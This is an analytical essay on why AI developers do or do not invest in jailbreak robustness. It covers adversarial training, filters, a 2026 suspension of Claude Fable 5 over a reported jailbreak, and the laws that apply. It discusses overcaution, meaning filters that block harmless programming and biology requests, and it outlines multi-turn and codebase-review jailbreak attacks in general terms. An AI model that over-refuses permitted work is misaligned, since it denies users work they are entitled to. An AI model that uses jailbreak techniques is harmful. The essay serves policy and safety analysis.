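Developers' system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, tend to give detailed attack results but only a sentence or two on how the models were trained against jailbreaks. OpenAI teaches its reasoning models the text of its safety policies and trains them to reason about those policies before answering. This method, which OpenAI also used for its open-weight gpt-oss models in 2025, does not require searching for attacks against the model being trained. Meta's method for Llama 3, described in a 2024 paper, is closer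 to adversarial training. It generates adversarial prompts automatically and mixes in harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Meta researchers have since released models trained with simple simulated injections and low-rank adapters to resist prompt injection.

Anthropic has written most explicitly about training its filters on jailbreaks. When it introduced stronger protections against weapons misuse in May 2025, it planned to respond to each newly discovered jailbreak by generating similar synthetic ones and training a new classifier on them.

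### Cheap and apparently unused

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta do not appear to have said that they use continuous or latent adversarial training in a released model. This is only weak evidence that they don't use it, since companies keep most of their training methods secret. But both methods have been public since 2024 and need little compute. If compute had been the obstacle, some large developer would probably have adopted one by now and mentioned it.

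Weak protection and needless refusals explain developers' apparent lack of interest better than compute does. At least one attack still succeeded on most requests to models trained by these methods in the tests by Hu and colleagues, and CAT models refused many harmless requests. A company that already has a filter would gain little from such a model and would annoy its customers. The apparent lack of interest therefore counts against the claim that compute decides adoption, but it is compatible with the broader claim that total cost does.

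Developers of open-weight models offer clearer evidence because they can't count on users to run a filter, so training matters more to them. Yet some seem to do little of it. In autumn 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models tested. As a US agency, CAISI has an interest in how American models compare, but the choice of test alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

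The networking company Cisco compared eight open-weight models in November 2025, using attacks spread over several turns of conversation. Success rates ranged from about 26% for a Google Gemma model to about 93% for Mistral Large 2. Cisco's researchers linked the differences to how much each developer emphasized safety relative to capability. Model size complicates the comparison, since the Gemma model has only 1 billion parameters.

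Low private gain explains differences of this size better than compute does. Compute is a poor explanation because training on a fixed set of jailbreaks cost Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues at most $20 a run, and any company that can pretrain a large model can afford that many times over. The private gain is low because the developer often earns nothing from people who download its model, and the victims of misuse have no easy way to hold the developer responsible. A cheaper method would make little difference to a developer whose gain might already be near zero.

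### Costly and adopted: the launch of Claude Fable 5

OpenAI has adopted a costly safeguard, safety reasoning, which uses up to 16% of compute. In the best-documented case, however, a model's safeguards cost its developer mostly in staff and customers.

Anthropic had withheld its Mythos models from the public since April 2026 because of their skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. On June 9, it released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for the public, had new filters on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). When a filter flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user received a notice. Claude Mythos 5, for selected organizations that defend important software, had fewer restrictions.

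The safeguards had drawbacks for both Anthropic and its customers. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company moved staff from other teams in the month before launch to double the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards. It also set the filters to block many requests it knew were probably harmless, with a wider safety margin than in any earlier launch. The filters limited Fable 5 to about the same performance as the older Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests, according to Anthropic's system card, even for security engineers who paid for the new model. Business customers had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate attacks.

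Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the general release by weeks or months. In terms of the adoption condition, the company accepted a higher $C_{\text{customers}}$ to reduce $C_{\text{delay}}$.

Before launch, outside participants in a bug bounty spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. In another prelaunch test, run by a partner, Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful single-turn requests about cyberattacks, even with any of 30 public jailbreak techniques. However, the UK's AI Security Institute made progress toward a universal jailbreak in a brief initial test, and Anthropic warned at launch that preventing all universal jailbreaks was probably impossible.

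No law required these safeguards, so Fable 5 counts against a simple version of the cost argument. But the safeguards let Anthropic sell a model it had been unwilling to sell without them. Even a safeguard that frustrates many customers can greatly benefit a developer that would otherwise have no product to offer them.

### The suspension

Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 three days after releasing it. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, trace the decision to Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Amazon researchers found a way past the model's safeguards, and Amazon notified Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the discovery on a call with White House officials about another subject. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did that day. Jassy added that he was concerned about the cyber abilities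 of every company's leading models.

On Friday, June 12, the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A letter from the Commerce Department, which arrived at 5:21 p.m., imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone. The US government had never before used export controls to stop access to an AI model already in wide public use.

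David Sacks, a White House adviser, gave the administration's side in a post summarized in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had found the jailbreak, and that Amodei refused when officials asked him to fix it or take the model down. Sacks considered a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon serious by definition, and thought Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety.

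A senior official made a harsher accusation in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Other officials said the government had told Anthropic that this launch would be the first test of a new executive order on AI. According to Fox Business, officials also said that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked Mythos 5's full cyber abilities. Officials quoted by The Decoder complained that Anthropic had released the model before the government could set up the clearinghouse meant to review such launches, although that review was supposedly voluntary.

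Another motive may have been officials' suspicion that a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak, according to a Semafor report cited by Nolan (2026) in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*. Semafor could not determine what evidence the officials had, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access with the company.

Anthropic disputed nearly all of this. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. According to the statement, the technique had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models could find without a jailbreak. People close to Anthropic told reporters that officials had given the company 90 minutes to act and no details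 in their first call, and that the company had never refused to fix anything.

Anthropic later reported that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then gave the same task to eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them could produce the same demonstration. More than 100 security experts and technology executives signed a letter asking the government to lift the controls, arguing that other models could find flaws too.

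Nolan, citing Axios, reports that an official responded to such comparisons by saying other models on the market did not pose the same risk, because none exceeded the level of capability Mythos had reached. Anthropic's comparison covers what the Amazon researchers obtained, but the government could reasonably worry about what else the same bypass might unlock in a more capable model. Nobody has published evidence that it unlocked anything more, however, and Anthropic maintains that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos. The public evidence therefore supports Anthropic's view of how serious the jailbreak was, although much of that evidence comes from Anthropic. The only evidence on whether Amodei refused to fix the jailbreak is the two sides' conflicting accounts.

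### The return, and the harmless requests blocked

Anthropic's technical staff went to Washington that weekend. On June 26, the government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1, after 18 full days. In a post quoted by Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

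The model returned with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. According to the law firm Steptoe, Anthropic agreed, as conditions of the model's return, to look for its own security flaws, coordinate future launches with the government, and report malicious use. Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models and a significant amount of computing power.

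The fix had a price for customers. The new classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming and debugging, though Anthropic gave no figure. Its published figures on blocked requests are incomplete, but they show large changes within a few months:

| When | Change to Fable's safeguards | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| June 9, 2026 | Launch, with a wide safety margin | Filters trigger in under 5% of sessions, counting harmful and harmless requests together |
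| July 1 | New cybersecurity classifier | More harmless programming requests flagged, by an undisclosed amount |
| August 7 | Biology filter retrained with narrower rules | About 85% fewer switches to a weaker model on biology questions |
| Release of Fable 5.1 | New cybersecurity safeguards | 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity |

Even the 5% limit allows a rate far above the 0.05% of traffic that Anthropic's weapons filters had refused on an earlier model. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 5% counts sessions, which can contain many exchanges, and includes requests that Anthropic was right to block. Still, the gap suggests that a filter covering all of cybersecurity and biology can disrupt customers many times more often than one covering a few weapons.

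### What one jailbreak can cost

Anthropic has not said how much revenue the suspension cost. If the two models would have earned only $1 million a day, the 18-day suspension cost $18 million. That would pay for 18 training and testing programs at $1 million each, the figure used earlier to compare training with filters. The loss may have been much larger, since Herrera and Nolan describe the controls as an existential threat to a company preparing to sell its shares.

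Weak robustness can therefore be very expensive for the company itself, which the usual cost argument leaves out. The potential loss increases the private gain $G$ from any safeguard that makes such an event less likely. The increase is largest for the companies with the most capable models, if officials do judge a jailbreak by what the model could do.

However, adversarial training probably would not have prevented this suspension. By Anthropic's account, the request resembled routine defensive work, and a model that refuses to look for flaws in code is less useful to programmers. The difficulty was deciding which requests the model should refuse, and a better search for attacks during training doesn't help with that decision.

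The government's demand also affects what a company gains from becoming more robust. According to Herrera and Nolan, officials reportedly insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass, though many experts believe that no known technique can provide them. If each attack has a chance $p$ of success and attackers make $n$ independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$P=1-(1-p)^n.$$

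In Anthropic's tests of its latest weapons filter, outsiders found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. At that rate, a service facing 10,000 similar attempts a day would have one about every 20 days. If the company made the filter ten times as robust, the chance of at least one in a year would still be about 84%. (The real chance could be higher or lower, because cybersecurity is a different subject and most attackers are less skilled than paid testers.)

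If the government suspended a model after any successful jailbreak, the tenfold improvement would lower the company's yearly risk of suspension only from nearly 100% to 84%, even though it prevents 90% of jailbreaks. A penalty proportional to the number or severity of jailbreaks would fall by about 90%, so it would reward the improvement much more. Demanding perfection therefore gives the company only a weak incentive to improve. The surest ways to meet that demand are to block the whole subject, as Anthropic nearly did with biology, or to withhold the model.

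The government eventually accepted an imperfect fix, since the new classifier still misses a small share of attempts that use the one technique it was built to stop. Anthropic has proposed a more graduated standard and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on four criteria: how far it takes the attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. If Anthropic's description of the Amazon technique is accurate, the technique would score low on at least the first criterion. Developers have an interest in a standard that excuses minor failures, but basing penalties on a model's robustness requires some scale of this kind.

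Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned in Nolan's report that the suspension could also make AI companies less open with the government. Amazon had found a weakness and told the developer, as a safety researcher would want, and the model was offline within days. Companies that expect the same result will have a reason to test less or to keep quiet about what they find.

### Costly and dropped

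Clear cases of a company abandoning a jailbreak defense because of its cost are hard to find. Amodei feared that some companies would remove their filters to save compute, and none seems to have announced doing so. The nearest examples are safeguards that Anthropic loosened because they bothered customers.

In June, Anthropic said that its policy of retaining data for 30 days had "real costs for us with customers" but was needed to research and reduce jailbreaks. By the later release of Fable 5.1, it had designed a replacement that keeps the data on cloud infrastructure the customer controls, according to its *Made with Fable 5.1*. Until the replacement was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5.1 without any retention. Pressure from customers evidently mattered enough for Anthropic to do without stored data from these customers temporarily.

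The change to the cybersecurity filter is similar. False positives fell by 60%, partly because Anthropic now allowed Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities, though not to develop ways of exploiting them. A few months earlier, the government had suspended the model over the Amazon technique, which had mostly got the model to look for vulnerabilities. What counts as a jailbreak therefore depends on a policy that a company can change.

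The biology filter shows that a company can reduce the burden on customers without giving up a safeguard. Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules with advice from experts, retrained it, and checked that it still generally triggered on dangerous research. The work took about two months. Professional biologists, a valuable group of customers, still bear much of the burden because they get a weaker model for virology, toxicology and molecular design.

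Developers made all three changes in response to drawbacks that customers noticed, not to the price of computing. The changes support the view that competition weakens safeguards, but mainly safeguards that make the product worse to use.

### The release pause of November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. He called the resulting delays "costly", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic had gone public eleven days earlier, and its value had already fallen from $2 trillion on the first day of trading to about $1.3 trillion.

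In the same essay, Amodei announced a separate delay of at least six weeks in training the next model, mainly to improve security and alignment. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is moving more than 100 more employees, including some senior technical leaders, to safety work after moving dozens earlier. This is a large expense, but most of it has little to do with jailbreaks. Only the pause on releases depends directly on whether the filters are good enough.

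That pause is the strongest evidence here against the claim that developers keep only the safeguards that burden them little. Delay is probably the largest burden in the adoption condition for a company whose rivals are a few months behind, and no law obliged Anthropic to accept it. A company that will not release a model until its filters are strong enough can release it sooner if it finds a stronger method. Spending on robustness can therefore reduce delay, although the usual argument assumes that such spending increases it.

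The pause was only days old in early December, so Anthropic has not yet had to maintain it under much competition, and it can end the pause whenever it judges the filters adequate. The company can also still use a model that it doesn't release to the public. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic was already using an unreleased model heavily in August for coding, agentic work and generating data, with no plan to sell it. The company gives up sales during such a pause but keeps much of the benefit to its own research.

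Axios reported in August that OpenAI was delaying its upcoming model Astra because it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities. Anthropic also slowed a launch over the same kind of risk.

Amodei argues in the essay that whether criminals can misuse a model depends on its developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them. He also claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. Zvi Mowshowitz agrees only in part, saying that Anthropic sometimes makes a near-term sacrifice to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes is forced to act by circumstances. The record on Fable 5 fits that description fairly well. Anthropic chose the wide safety margin, the government forced the new classifier, and customers' complaints preceded much of the loosening.

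### What the law requires

A rule that applied to all companies could remove the competitive disadvantage of costly safeguards, but current laws mostly require companies to write down what they do, test it and report failures.

The European Union comes closest to requiring robustness. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. The Act sets no maximum attack success rate for these models. Companies may sign an accompanying code of practice to show compliance, and it also commits them to safety measures that are sufficiently robust against pressure such as jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the code in 2025, and Meta declined. The code leaves "sufficiently" to judgment and doesn't prescribe a method, so a company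 can rely on filters, training or both. The Act separately requires robustness of AI systems in high-risk uses such as hiring, but a general chatbot doesn't fall under that rule merely because someone can jailbreak it.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company assesses catastrophic risks and how well its safeguards reduce them. Companies must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. A company with weak safeguards could comply if it described them honestly and followed its framework.

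New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to the trade publication The Paypers, it will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million. At the 6.7 cents per exchange assumed earlier, a popular service could earn that in two days from about 15 million exchanges.

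Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, that also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Audits could make it harder for a company to weaken a safeguard in secret. Fudenberg and Koh found that this kind of secrecy is one of the conditions that make restraint hardest to sustain.

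None of the three state laws sets a minimum level of jailbreak resistance. Anthropic's own policy was stricter in one respect. In its 2025 report on protections against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Anthropic wrote that the policy required the company to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model in those subjects. But it acknowledged that people could reasonably interpret this standard in more than one way.

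The June export controls did more than any of these laws to force a change in one model's robustness, although Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organization, told Herrera and Nolan that the controls were on "very shaky legal ground". They applied only to Anthropic, which had to harden its filter and accept more needless refusals. Its rivals could keep selling models that, by Anthropic's account, would perform the same task without a jailbreak. Such a rule adds to Anthropic's competitive disadvantage, and the company has asked for regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers.
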